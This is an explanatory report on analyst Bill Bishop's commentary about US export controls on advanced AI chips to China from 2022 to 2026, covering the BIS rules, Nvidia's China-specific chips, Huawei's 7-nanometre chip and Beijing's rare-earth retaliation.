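# Bill Bishop on US chip export controls against China, 2022 to 2026

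## Who is Bill Bishop, and which chip controls has he been writing about?

Bill Bishop is an American analyst of Chinese politics who writes the newsletter Sinocism and co-hosts the podcast Sharp China. Since October 2022 he has used both to cover the US export controls that limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. His commentary spans two presidents and several policy reversals. He opposed the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, sell stronger products to Chinese buyers, largely because he doubted that sales would slow Beijing's drive for self-reliance, its policy of replacing foreign technology with Chinese technology.

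### The newsletter and the podcast

Bishop's background is in media and business. He co-founded the financial news site MarketWatch in the late 1990s, spent about a decade in China and has lived in Washington since 2015, according to the Lowy Institute think tank's biography, *Bill Bishop*. He reads Chinese fluently. The host of The Rebooting Show's *Sinocism's Bill Bishop on building a solo publishing business* said Bishop likes to make clear that he is a China analyst, not a journalist. How much weight his remarks on chips can carry depends on the subject. He draws on many years of daily reading to interpret what a Politburo document implies about Beijing's next move but, like most commentators, relies on other people's expertise to judge how far a Huawei processor trails an Nvidia one.

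Sinocism began as a free newsletter in 2011 or 2012 (accounts differ). In 2017 Bishop became the first publisher on the newsletter platform Substack, which said at the time that he had more than 30,000 subscribers, mostly diplomats, policymakers, financial professionals, journalists and academics. On his current subscription page, *Get smarter about China*, he claims nearly 400,000 readers and charges $20 a month or $218 a year. Most of them presumably read only the free issues, since the Lowy Institute, in its biography of him, puts the number who pay in the "thousands".

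The paid edition goes out four times a week. An issue typically opens with a short comment from Bishop, sometimes only a few lines. A summary of the day's top items follows, with long excerpts, translated passages from party documents or state media, and links to Chinese and English reports. Bishop adds his own remarks to some items.

Bishop has more room to argue on Sharp China, a podcast he launched with Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, in late 2022, around the time of the first chip controls. Andrew Sharp hosts and asks the questions. Thompson wrote that he had always hoped for more of Bishop's own opinions on the news and that the show would make space for them. The podcast's directory entry, Sharp and Bishop's *Sharp China with Bill Bishop* (2022), lists 134 episodes and active years of 2022 to 2026.

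This way of publishing makes Bishop's position hard to determine. His views on the controls are scattered over several years of issues and episodes, often a sentence or a paragraph at a time, and many of the fuller comments are behind the paywall. A remark from July 2025 about a weak Nvidia chip can't be taken as his view of a much stronger one five months later. When an issue of Sinocism includes a passage from the *People's Daily*, it is because Bishop thought subscribers should read it, not necessarily because he agrees with it. Podcast show notes list the topics of a conversation but not his conclusions. The firmest evidence is a dated comment in his own words, from the free text of an issue or from a recording or transcript. His spoken remarks are less precise than his written ones, but often franker.

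### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It publishes technical thresholds, and anyone who wants to send a product above a threshold to China must first apply for a licence. BIS decides the application under a stated policy, which may be a "presumption of denial" (BIS nearly always refuses) or "case-by-case review" (BIS may approve, with conditions). Washington can therefore loosen the controls without changing the thresholds by changing how it treats applications, and most of the Trump-era argument has been about such changes.

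The October 7 controls are the rules of 7 October 2022 and their later updates. BIS set performance limits for chips and required licences for tools going to Chinese factories that make advanced logic or memory chips. It also barred Americans from supporting such factories without permission. The rules also apply to some goods made outside the United States. BIS claims authority over Nvidia's processors, which are made in Taiwan, because the factories there use American technology. The United States also needed allies' help to control chipmaking tools, since Dutch and Japanese firms make some of the most important machines. Both governments brought in their own restrictions in 2023.

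The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it met two thresholds. The first was a processing power score of at least 4,800, which BIS calculates by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second threshold was a speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips, which is exactly the A100's speed.

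Nvidia cut the A100's link speed to 400 gigabytes per second and called the result the A800, which it could sell in China without a licence. The A800 kept all of the A100's processing power, but its slower links were a disadvantage when thousands of chips trained one AI model together (training builds a model; inference runs the finished model for users). Nvidia did the same with its next chip, the H100, and sold the version with slower links as the H800.

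In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls, so both the A800 and the H800 were covered. BIS also added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip, so that a company could not avoid the controls by selling more and smaller chips of the same quality.

Nvidia then designed the H20. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a processing score of 2,368 (148 × 16). The new rule's lower tier of restrictions began at 2,400 for a chip of its density, so the H20 was about one per cent below the threshold. There was no limit on memory bandwidth, and the H20 had more of it than the H100, which has nearly seven times its processing score. Inference, or serving a finished model to users, depends heavily on moving data in and out of memory. The H20 became worth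 fighting over because it was quite good at inference despite its low processing score.

The H200, the best chip in Nvidia's Hopper generation, is in a different class. It has the same processing power as the H100, a score of roughly 15,800, but more and faster memory. Blackwell is the next generation, and in 2025 Nvidia proposed a reduced Blackwell chip, the B30A, for China.

### The changes in order

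The Biden administration tightened the rules about once a year. The Trump administration has changed direction several times, beginning with the H20 chip. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes a halt to H20 sales to China in April 2025 and a quiet reversal three months later.

| Date | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips, supercomputing parts and chipmaking tools going to China. |
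| 17 October 2023 | BIS drops the link-speed test, adds performance density and extends the chip limits to more countries, to stop resale to China. |
| 2 December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory that AI chips need) and 24 further types of chipmaking tool, and puts 140 more entities on its trade blacklist. |
| January 2025 | In its last days the Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and tightens the checks that chip factories must run on their customers. |
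| April 2025 | The Trump administration tells Nvidia that the H20, and any chip matching its memory or link bandwidth, now needs a licence. Sales stop. |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. |
| July 2025 | The administration assures Nvidia that it will license the H20 after all. |
| August 2025 | Trump confirms that Nvidia and its rival AMD will hand the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales in China. |
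| September 2025 | BIS extends its blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed firms, then suspends the change for a year in November under a trade truce. |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States. Blackwell stays off the list. |
| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and similar chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. |
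| 19 November 2026 | BIS restricts the renting of advanced chips abroad to Chinese companies. |

The January 2026 rule put the December announcement into legal form. BIS set limits on the processing score (21,000) and memory bandwidth that allowed exports of the H200 but not of full Blackwell chips. Exporters must show that American customers are not going short, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume sold in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they go to China. Because this testing brings the chips from Taiwan into the United States, the government can collect its 25% as an import tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which was a problem for the 15% arrangement.

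### The position in late 2026

BIS has used its new discretion to approve a large number of chip exports to China. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records showing that companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China. BIS approved about a quarter of them, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which are both on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The approvals came within six months, according to a Reuters story that Deccan Chronicle ran as *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head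 of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up H200 applications.

A licence only permits shipment, so the 879,868 figure is a poor guide to the computing power China has gained. In July Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The November records do not establish how many had arrived since. The low number in July was partly due to Beijing, which had its own reasons to discourage purchases.

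While it licensed sales, the administration closed a gap that had existed since the controls began. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore rent thousands of them in a country such as Malaysia. The new BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing access to future exports.

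"Significant" means a combined processing score above 12 million, counted across linked sites, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 H200 chips, a small cluster for a company that trains leading models. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which no one had ever enforced. Oddly, BIS did not write the new rule alone. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

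The administration shows no sign of withdrawing the H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect, but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

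Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the best-known advocate of selling to China, resigned on 12 November. Nvidia named its finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim leader, but its board reinstated Huang eleven days after he resigned. A committee of independent directors is still investigating the press reports that led to the upheaval, which said a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. By 2 December he was again publicly defending licensed sales, arguing that restrictions could hand Huawei a protected home market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

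Congress may take part of the decision away from the president. House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, and Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that one of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the package, and BIS was still licensing the H200 case by case.

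## How did he read the Biden-era controls, and did he think they were working?

Within a week of the October 7 controls, Bishop told readers that they were a bigger step than most people realised. He was much less direct in the free text of Sinocism about whether they worked. His comments there from the Biden years mostly concern how far Washington had gone, who stood to lose and how Beijing would react. His clearest remarks on what China could and couldn't make came in 2025 and 2026, when Washington was debating whether to loosen the controls.

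### The October 2022 rules

In *Plenum communique and Party Congress chatter; Response to US semiconductor decoupling* (12 October 2022), Bishop called the rules a "massive US escalation of technology decoupling", meaning the deliberate separation of two technology industries that depend on each other. BIS had published the rules five days earlier, and he admitted that everyone was still working out their effects. But he thought many people underestimated those effects, both on supply chains and on US-China relations.

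The first of those effects was already visible. According to the same issue, some foreign companies were removing staff and stopping support for Chinese customers. Chip factories depend on this support because their machines need regular servicing from the firms that built them.

Bishop thought the rules mattered, as did the Washington think tank CSIS, whose paper *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called them "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations." Bishop also described how the rules looked from Beijing. The Chinese government appeared to have respected American red lines on technology exports to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and it believed Washington had punished it anyway. Bishop concluded that Xi would at some point have to retaliate much harder than before.

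His warning about relations has held up well. According to the journal American Affairs, when Xi spoke to Biden in April 2024, he apparently treated the export controls as a red line nearly as serious as American support for Taiwan independence. Beijing normally ranks Taiwan well above its other red lines.

### An aim with no end point

In the 12 October issue, Bishop complained that the White House's newly published National Security Strategy, which had a section titled "Out-competing China and Constraining Russia", did not seem to define the "desired end state" of out-competing China. He allowed that the classified version might, but the public one read to him like "a bit of a mishmash of interagency agendas and compromises".

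Bishop wrote only a few lines about what the controls were meant to achieve, but that question is the main reason people still disagree about whether they work. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, came closest to stating an official aim in September 2022. Washington had previously used a "sliding scale", letting China buy better chips over time as long as it stayed behind the cutting edge. Sullivan said the United States would now "maintain as large of a lead as possible", as CSIS recounted in *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*. *Back to the Future*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, calls the new policy "freeze-in-place". The limits stay roughly where they are while American chips improve, so the gap should widen every year.

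"As large as possible" doesn't specify how big a lead would be enough, or how much lost business and Chinese retaliation would be too much. The same fact can therefore be used to argue that the controls worked or that they failed. A Chinese chip about five years behind the best in the world, much like Huawei's in 2023, is a failure if the aim was to hold Chinese factories at their 2022 limit, but a fairly good result if the aim was a long lead.

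### The Mate 60 Pro

On 29 August 2023, Huawei released a new phone, the Mate 60 Pro, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who was in charge of the export controls, was visiting China. Bishop put the early launch in the headline of his issue that day, *Mortgage rate cuts; Raimondo meets Li Qiang; Huawei launches 5G phone early* (2023). He called it an "orchestrated snub to Raimondo", a phrase that Jordan Schneider quoted and agreed with in ChinaTalk's *Huawei's Breakthrough* (2023). Schneider reasoned that state media would never have celebrated the phone so loudly if Beijing had been worried about upsetting the visit. Bishop's podcast was blunter. A September episode of Sinocism's *Sharp China* was billed as "More Fallout from the Huawei FU".

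All of this is about political intent, which is Bishop's subject. It doesn't settle how good the chip was.

The phone's processor was a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. The nanometre figure refers to a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers are newer. BIS had set its limit for logic chips at 14 to 16 nanometres, so SMIC was well past it. The best tool for making 7-nanometre chips is an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints circuits with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it had no licence to sell them to China.

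SMIC used older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead. It split each fine pattern into several coarser ones and printed them on top of one another, a technique called multi-patterning. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* compares this to building up a detailed picture from overlapping stencils, and notes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had made its early 7-nanometre chips the same way. The method is slow and wasteful, and CSIS said as few as 15% of the chips might be usable.

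Huawei's chip showed that the controls had not capped Chinese manufacturing at 14 nanometres. It also showed a weakness in BIS's rules, since machines sold for making older chips could make much better ones. But it was poor evidence that the controls had pushed China into a breakthrough. SMIC was already making small quantities of 7-nanometre chips for Bitcoin mining before October 2022. TSMC was mass-producing 7-nanometre chips by 2019, and Apple announced a phone with a 3-nanometre chip the month after Huawei's launch.

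The main unknown was how many of these chips China could make. In early October, Raimondo told senators that reports of the chip were "incredibly disturbing" and that she needed "different tools" to enforce the controls (Lim 2023, *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei's new phone 'incredibly disturbing'*). Two weeks earlier, she had said there was "no evidence" that China could make such chips at scale. The two statements are compatible, though politicians tended to quote only the one that supported their position. ChinaTalk thought making an AI chip differed only in degree from what Huawei and SMIC had already done, and cited a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Chinese companies would have chips like Nvidia's A100 in significant volumes within two years.

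Rhodium Group reported in July 2025 that American officials privately estimated Huawei could make 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, while others projected 700,000 or more. It also reported that Nvidia had already shipped over 3.6 million Blackwell processors that year. The Huawei estimates differ partly because the higher one counts processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) that Huawei got from TSMC through two obscure Chinese design firms. The higher estimate therefore includes chips made possible by evading the controls, as well as Chinese manufacturing. Bishop brought up the TSMC dies in an August 2025 interview. On these figures, the restrictions on chipmaking tools were holding China back more than the Mate 60 headlines implied, while the policing of orders at TSMC was working much less well.

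### The updates of 2023 and 2024

BIS tightened the rules seven weeks after Huawei's launch. In *Belt and Road Forum; US updates semiconductor controls; Cheng Lei speaks* (2023), Bishop wrote that "As expected, Nvidia appears to be the biggest loser", because of the chips it had modified for China. He was right about the A800 and H800, which Nvidia could no longer sell freely in China, but less right about the company as a whole. Rhodium Group wrote that one apparent purpose of the update was to deter chip firms from designing high-performance products for the Chinese market at all. Nvidia still designed the H20 before the end of the year and kept selling to China until April 2025.

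Bishop recorded a long conversation with Ben Thompson and Andrew Sharp on 15 November 2023, the afternoon of a Xi-Biden summit. The notes to Sinocism's *A Sharp Tech and Sharp China Crossover on the Chip Ban* list the ban, US-China relations and podcasting among the subjects. They link to a full transcript but do not summarise his arguments.

By late 2024 his podcast was spending more time on enforcement. The listing for Sharp China (2025) describes an episode of 30 October 2024 on TSMC's sales to firms linked to Huawei, the Commerce Department's oversight, and loopholes that Huawei and SMIC routinely used. When the Biden administration issued its last big update to the controls that December, Bishop and Sharp discussed why some people thought it too weak and whether Washington's toughness on China had peaked.

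Specialists disagreed sharply about that update. A ChinaTalk article that Sinocism's *Sharp China* included in its readings for listeners praised the 2022 rules but argued that the controls were failing to slow Chinese chipmaking. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* argued that markets had misread the new rules as lightweight when they were powerful measures against Huawei and SMIC. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* called them a "bombshell". Bishop may have agreed with none of these views. Still, people who want controls to succeed have more reason to worry about leaks and weak enforcement than people who thought the policy was a mistake from the start.

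### Did the controls speed up self-reliance?

The most serious argument against the controls is that they made China try harder to make its own chips. Before October 2022, Chinese companies that wanted good AI chips bought them from Nvidia, and factories that wanted good machines bought foreign ones. Local suppliers had worse products, so they struggled to find customers who might have helped them improve. The Party wanted self-reliance, but for most companies it meant paying more for something inferior. Once Washington had cut them off, or might do so at any moment, buying Chinese products became a sensible precaution.

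Rhodium Group says the controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. It thinks a strategy of keeping China dependent on American technology was arguably viable before October 2022, but that Chinese firms have learned from three years of restrictions to hedge even if Washington relents.

Soon after the rules came out, Reuters reported that Beijing was preparing more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion) of support for its chip industry over five years, as relayed in ChinaTalk's *A Bombshell For U.S.-China Tech Relations*. In September 2023 the state's main chip investment fund set a target of 300 billion yuan for its third round, up from 200 billion in 2019, according to the Singapore research school RSIS (2023).

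Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, thinks this argument that the controls created China's goal of self-reliance "gets the chronology backward", as Tufts University quotes him. He said in Noahpinion's interview *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"* that Chinese leaders had talked about ending their reliance on the United States since at least 2014 and were already spending billions of dollars a year on it. He also saw no sign at the time that funding had risen.

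The 2023 fund is only weak evidence against that last point. Its target was 50% above the previous round, which had been 44% above the first, years before the October 7 controls. A report from the first week of the controls is stronger evidence against Miller. Caixin's *Can Beefed Up U.S. Chip Restrictions Energize China's Local Tech Push?* (2022) agreed that China had sought self-sufficiency in chips for over a decade, but added that the effort had accelerated after Washington blacklisted Huawei, so American pressure had already sped it up once. The goal is clearly older than the controls, but it is much harder to say how much faster China has moved because of them.

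In February 2025, Thompson proposed lifting the ban on chips and tightening the one on chipmaking equipment, so that Chinese buyers would have less reason to switch to Huawei and Huawei would find it harder to make a substitute. He conceded in Stratechery that ending the chip ban might be a mistake, but said the further restrictions that others wanted might be one too.

He and Bishop debated the chip ban on a joint podcast on 19 February. A few weeks earlier, the Chinese lab DeepSeek had released R1, a model good enough to convince many people that the controls had failed, although DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer legally buy. The notes to Sinocism's *Sharp China* list "an extended debate on the chip ban", including its long-term consequences and whether Washington could still change course. The full episode is for paying subscribers, and the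 notes do not include Bishop's side. A week later, Bishop and Sharp returned to the idea of lifting the controls on chips while restricting chipmaking tools.

TBPN Digest's *Bill Bishop on why selling H20 chips to China is strategically naive* (2025) summarizes his August 2025 interview with the technology talk show TBPN. Bishop pointed to a Politburo study session that April at which Xi had called for China to build its own AI stack, meaning the chips, software tools and models that work together. He said the Party would pursue this whatever Washington sold, and that Chinese companies might prefer Nvidia but could not put that preference above the Party's. If so, selling chips to China undoes the delay that withholding them causes.

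This argument is good for 2025 but weaker for 2022, because Xi gave that instruction after two and a half years of controls, so it can't show what he would have done without them. Bishop and Rhodium disagree less here than they seem to. Rhodium thinks the controls accelerated the drive, but it doubts that sales would now reverse that and considers it "likely premature" to call the controls a failure. China may be trying harder because of the controls and still be further behind than it would have been with free access to foreign chips and machines.

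In trying harder, China could also spend money on the wrong things. After the Mate 60 launch, Thompson argued in a passage that ChinaTalk quoted that the phone was a propaganda victory that might distract Chinese leaders from developing domestic lithography machines, which could take 15 years. China would need those machines to be independent, and would have to start with technology from around the turn of the century. Making 7-nanometre chips on imported machines looked much better, but it left China dependent on foreign equipment.

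Bishop came closest to judging the controls' results in February 2026, when he told TBPN that China could make what looked like decent inference chips but not the chips it needed for training. He did not say how much of that shortfall the controls had caused, and in the same interview he called them "not a clean set of controls by any means". If he was right, Beijing still needed Nvidia for the most demanding work after more than a decade of pursuing self-reliance, the last three years of it under the October 7 controls.

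## How did he expect Beijing to retaliate, and what did it do?

American carmakers and weapons manufacturers depended in turn on Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. In October 2022, Bishop suggested that Beijing might exploit this. Beijing did so in April 2025, although in response to tariffs rather than chip controls, and it affected Washington much more than his 2022 comments had implied.

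### The October 2022 forecast

Beijing did little in the first days after BIS published the October 7 controls. Bishop attributed this to the 20th Party Congress, which would open that Sunday and where Xi was about to take a third term as leader. He thought policymakers were concentrating on it completely. He didn't take their silence to mean they would let the matter go.

He thought that retaliating against Apple would also do a lot of damage to China's own economy. Boeing made more sense to him as a target, but Beijing was already punishing it. He also raised rare earths: "I would not be surprised to see rare earths weaponized."

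His prediction was cautious. He gave no date and ended by asking readers for their own guesses. He was more certain that Beijing could not just issue empty threats this time.

The earlier empty threats dated from 2019. That May, during Trump's first trade war, Xi visited a rare earth company in Jiangxi, a province important for mining and processing the metals. He also laid a wreath at the monument marking the start of the Long March, the Communists' retreat of the 1930s. Bishop wrote at the time that the trip looked like a signal that China might restrict rare earth exports, and official media published a series of commentaries on the idea over the following days. But Beijing never introduced rare earth export controls during the 2019–2020 trade war, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

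Bishop also doubted that rare earths were as good a weapon as Xi might think. If China cut off the United States, every other country that bought Chinese rare earths would worry that it might be next.

### Micron, gallium and germanium

In May 2023 Chinese regulators banned operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips made by Micron, the leading American memory producer, which was selling $3.3 billion of goods a year in China. This was Beijing's first big retaliation, and it was not on Bishop's list. The official reason was cybersecurity, but according to TIME, Chinese diplomats privately admitted that the ban was retaliation for the October 7 controls.

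In July 2023 the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced that from 1 August exporters would need a licence for gallium and germanium, which are used in chips but are not rare earths. The German broadcaster DW reported that China supplied 94% of the world's gallium and 83% of its germanium, and described the move as retaliation for the American rules of the previous October. In *Politburo study session; Export controls on key semiconductor elements; Yellen to China* (2023), Bishop called the move "clearly a response", but saw no indication that Beijing would refuse the licences.

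That was a sensible reservation, because a licence requirement need not stop any trade. Ministry officials can approve applications quickly, delay them or turn down buyers from one country, without announcing a new policy each time. TechCentral's *‘Just the start’: China retaliates against US in chip war* (2023) reported that an influential Chinese trade adviser had called the controls "just a start". Bishop and Andrew Sharp discussed on that month's podcast why the new rules might hurt China more than its rivals, according to Sinocism's notes.

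The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that Beijing uses the shortages and licence backlogs created by such controls as part of a longer strategy to speed up the transfer of foreign technology to China and gain control of entire supply chains. It doubts that retaliation is their main purpose. If so, Beijing might have introduced some of these controls even without the October 7 rules.

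That explanation works less well for December 2024. On 2 December BIS issued a large update to the chip controls. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightened its checks on graphite, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024). Beijing had clearly prepared its response in advance. Trivium China's *China showcases its export control regime with new critical minerals curbs* called the move a marked change after two years in which China's response had been "measured and relatively restrained".

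Beijing took about 26 months to make the kind of direct, painful reply to chip controls that Bishop had expected after the Congress, and even then it did not restrict rare earths. But China had just consolidated its list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* warned that Beijing could use the list to ban other minerals.

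### Rare earths in 2025

Trump announced a new 34% tariff on Chinese goods on 2 April 2025. Bishop wrote the same day that Beijing's response might include controls on more minerals, action against American firms, tariffs and a currency devaluation. Two days later, in *China responds to US tariffs* (2025), he reported measures in all of those areas except the currency.

One of them was a licence requirement for seven of the 17 rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep working at high temperatures. Trivium China's *Tariff trouble turns into rare earth rumble* (2025) explained that licensing would let Beijing cut off American companies while still supplying everyone else. In theory, this solved the problem Bishop had raised in 2022, but the shortages spread well beyond the United States. By June, his podcast had an episode that Sinocism described as discussing "A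 Global Rare Earth Emergency" and its possible downsides for China.

By then, American carmakers were close to stopping production because they could not get magnets. Trump and Xi spoke by phone on 5 June. That day, in Sinocism's *Xi and Trump have a call, Geneva "truce" looks to be back*, Bishop wrote that Beijing had been "smart" to build its control system around rare earths, especially magnets, and to describe the controls as a matter of national security rather than trade. Washington had always described its chip controls the same way, partly to keep them out of trade talks. Beijing now had its own security controls that it could offer to relax in exchange.

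Bishop also noticed that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had joined the American negotiating team. Lutnick's department runs the export controls, so Bishop thought they were probably now negotiable.

The larger confrontation came in the autumn. On 29 September, BIS extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies, a change usually called the 50% rule. Ten days later, the Chinese ministry responded with new export controls, according to *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* by the trade-law scholar Cui. From 1 December, a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export any product that contained more than 0.1% of Chinese rare earths or was made with Chinese production technology, according to Ma (2025). Beijing was now claiming authority over goods made anywhere with its metals or know-how, as BIS already did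 with foreign-made chips.

Bishop hadn't foreseen this in 2022, and he thought it surprised the Trump administration too. In *PRC expands export controls; Soft holiday spending; Li Qiang in DPRK* (2025), he called it a "massive escalation" and, if it was a reaction to the 50% rule, a disproportionate one. He may have doubted that the rule alone explained it, since the following week's podcast covered why that view was "overly simplistic", according to Sinocism's notes. Another likely motive was Trump and Xi's approaching meeting. CSIS's *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025) observed that the new rules gave Beijing more leverage for it.

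Bishop credited China with "escalation dominance" in rare earths and clean-energy technology, meaning it could keep raising the stakes there beyond what the other side could match. He thought the United States had real leverage in other areas but had been unwilling to use much of it. He wondered whether Beijing was close to going too far by making Trump look weak. The next day Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

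### The truce in South Korea

Trump did not carry out the threat. After he met Xi in Busan on 30 October, China suspended the 9 October controls for a year, and the United States suspended the 50% rule for a year. Washington also halved its 20% fentanyl tariff, and China started buying American soybeans again.

Bishop considered the Chinese suspension the most meaningful part of the deal. In *Outcomes of Trump-Xi meeting; No deal yet for Nvidia chips; Gaokao* (2025), he wrote that he believed this was the first time Washington had conceded on export controls in a trade negotiation with China, and he took it as a sign of "just how effective" the rare earth controls were. In June he had quoted a reminder from Rush Doshi, a former Biden official, that Trump had already offered such a trade in his first term, when he proposed lifting controls on the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE to get a deal.

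The two governments disagreed about what China had given up. According to OSW's *The Trump–Xi meeting. A fragile truce on unclear conditions* (2025), Beijing announced only that it was suspending the October rules. The White House claimed that China had also agreed to the "de facto removal" of the controls it had imposed since 2023, with general licences for American users and their suppliers. Under Beijing's version, the April licensing system stayed in place, and officials could slow shipments again at any time.

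Either way, Beijing had not overreached by much, at least in the short term. Trivium China (2025) thought the meeting had vindicated China's strategy of "proportional retaliation". Bishop had thought the October measures were disproportionate, but he agreed that they had worked. His 2022 forecast had been most wrong on this point, since he had correctly predicted which tool Beijing would use but doubted that it would be very effective.

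### Did rare earths change American policy?

According to the TBPN Digest summary of his August 2025 interview, Bishop was already arguing before the truce that Beijing's early rare earth restrictions had effectively paused any further tightening of US export controls, and that Washington had shelved planned action on chips. The summary is machine-written, so its details are less reliable than something Bishop wrote himself, but the general point agrees with what he published later.

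On 13 January 2026, Bishop wrote about Trump's new threat of a 25% tariff on any country doing business with Iran, which would have included China. He said in *CCDI; H200s; US-China; Zhong Caiwen; Short newsletter today* (2026) that the threat probably did not apply to China, because the administration "has been cowed by the rare earths controls". This is the strongest phrase in his own writing, but he was explaining a tariff decision, so it would be a stretch to cite it as his explanation for the Nvidia sales.

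His explanation for those sales was different, and it supports the rival view that Washington loosened the controls for its own commercial reasons. According to the August summary, he attributed the return of the H20 to direct lobbying by Jensen Huang. In February 2026, TBPN's *FULL INTERVIEW* (2026) asked him why the United States was selling chips to China when American labs couldn't get enough of them. Bishop answered that Huang could go directly to Trump and persuade him. Trump also had a financial reason to agree, since the government was to take 25% of the H200 revenue.

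Events also favour the commercial explanation for the H200. Busan produced no agreement on advanced Nvidia chips, and Trump approved the H200 less than six weeks later. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, which would be odd if it had extracted the approval as a concession. Still, the wish for calm may have made Trump easier to persuade. Bishop's podcast that week paired the H200 news with "U.S. Concessions Piling Up Amid a Push for 'Stability'".

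Rare earths explain what Washington stopped doing much better than Nvidia's sales do. Nvidia's sales don't explain why BIS suspended the 50% rule, and China's ministry announced that suspension together with its own suspension. The H20's return is harder to explain because it came the month after Lutnick joined the talks and also after Huang's lobbying, and either could have been enough.

The caution lasted into 2026. After Trump visited Beijing in May, Brookings (2026) described his administration as stuck, because new competitive measures risked another cycle of escalation but restraint looked like accommodation. According to Sinocism's notes, Bishop and Sharp discussed whether the official talk of "strategic stability" was "a calculated stalling tactic from both sides".

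Stalling makes sense for Washington if Beijing's leverage is going to shrink. Bishop thought it would if the United States and its allies invested seriously in other sources. He complained that the Biden administration had identified the problem without producing a solution. By February 2026, China had alarmed Japan in just the way he had described in 2022, by starting to restrict rare earths to the country in a dispute over the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. Bishop told TBPN that even if the two governments made up, there was in some ways "no going back", because Japan now knew it had to protect its supply chains.

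How quickly anyone can do that is uncertain. The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, expects the West to have meaningful alternatives at every stage of production by late 2027, although China will still do most of the processing. A column quoted in RFF's *Axios* (2026) was more pessimistic about the United States alone, putting China's share of separation and magnet manufacturing at about 90% and saying American alternatives "won't be ready for years". The two forecasts are compatible if Australia, Canada and Brazil supply much of what the United States can't.

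Washington tightened the chip rules again before it had those alternatives. The BIS rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, just over a year after the truce. The pause that Bishop described in August 2025 had already failed once, when BIS issued the 50% rule that September.

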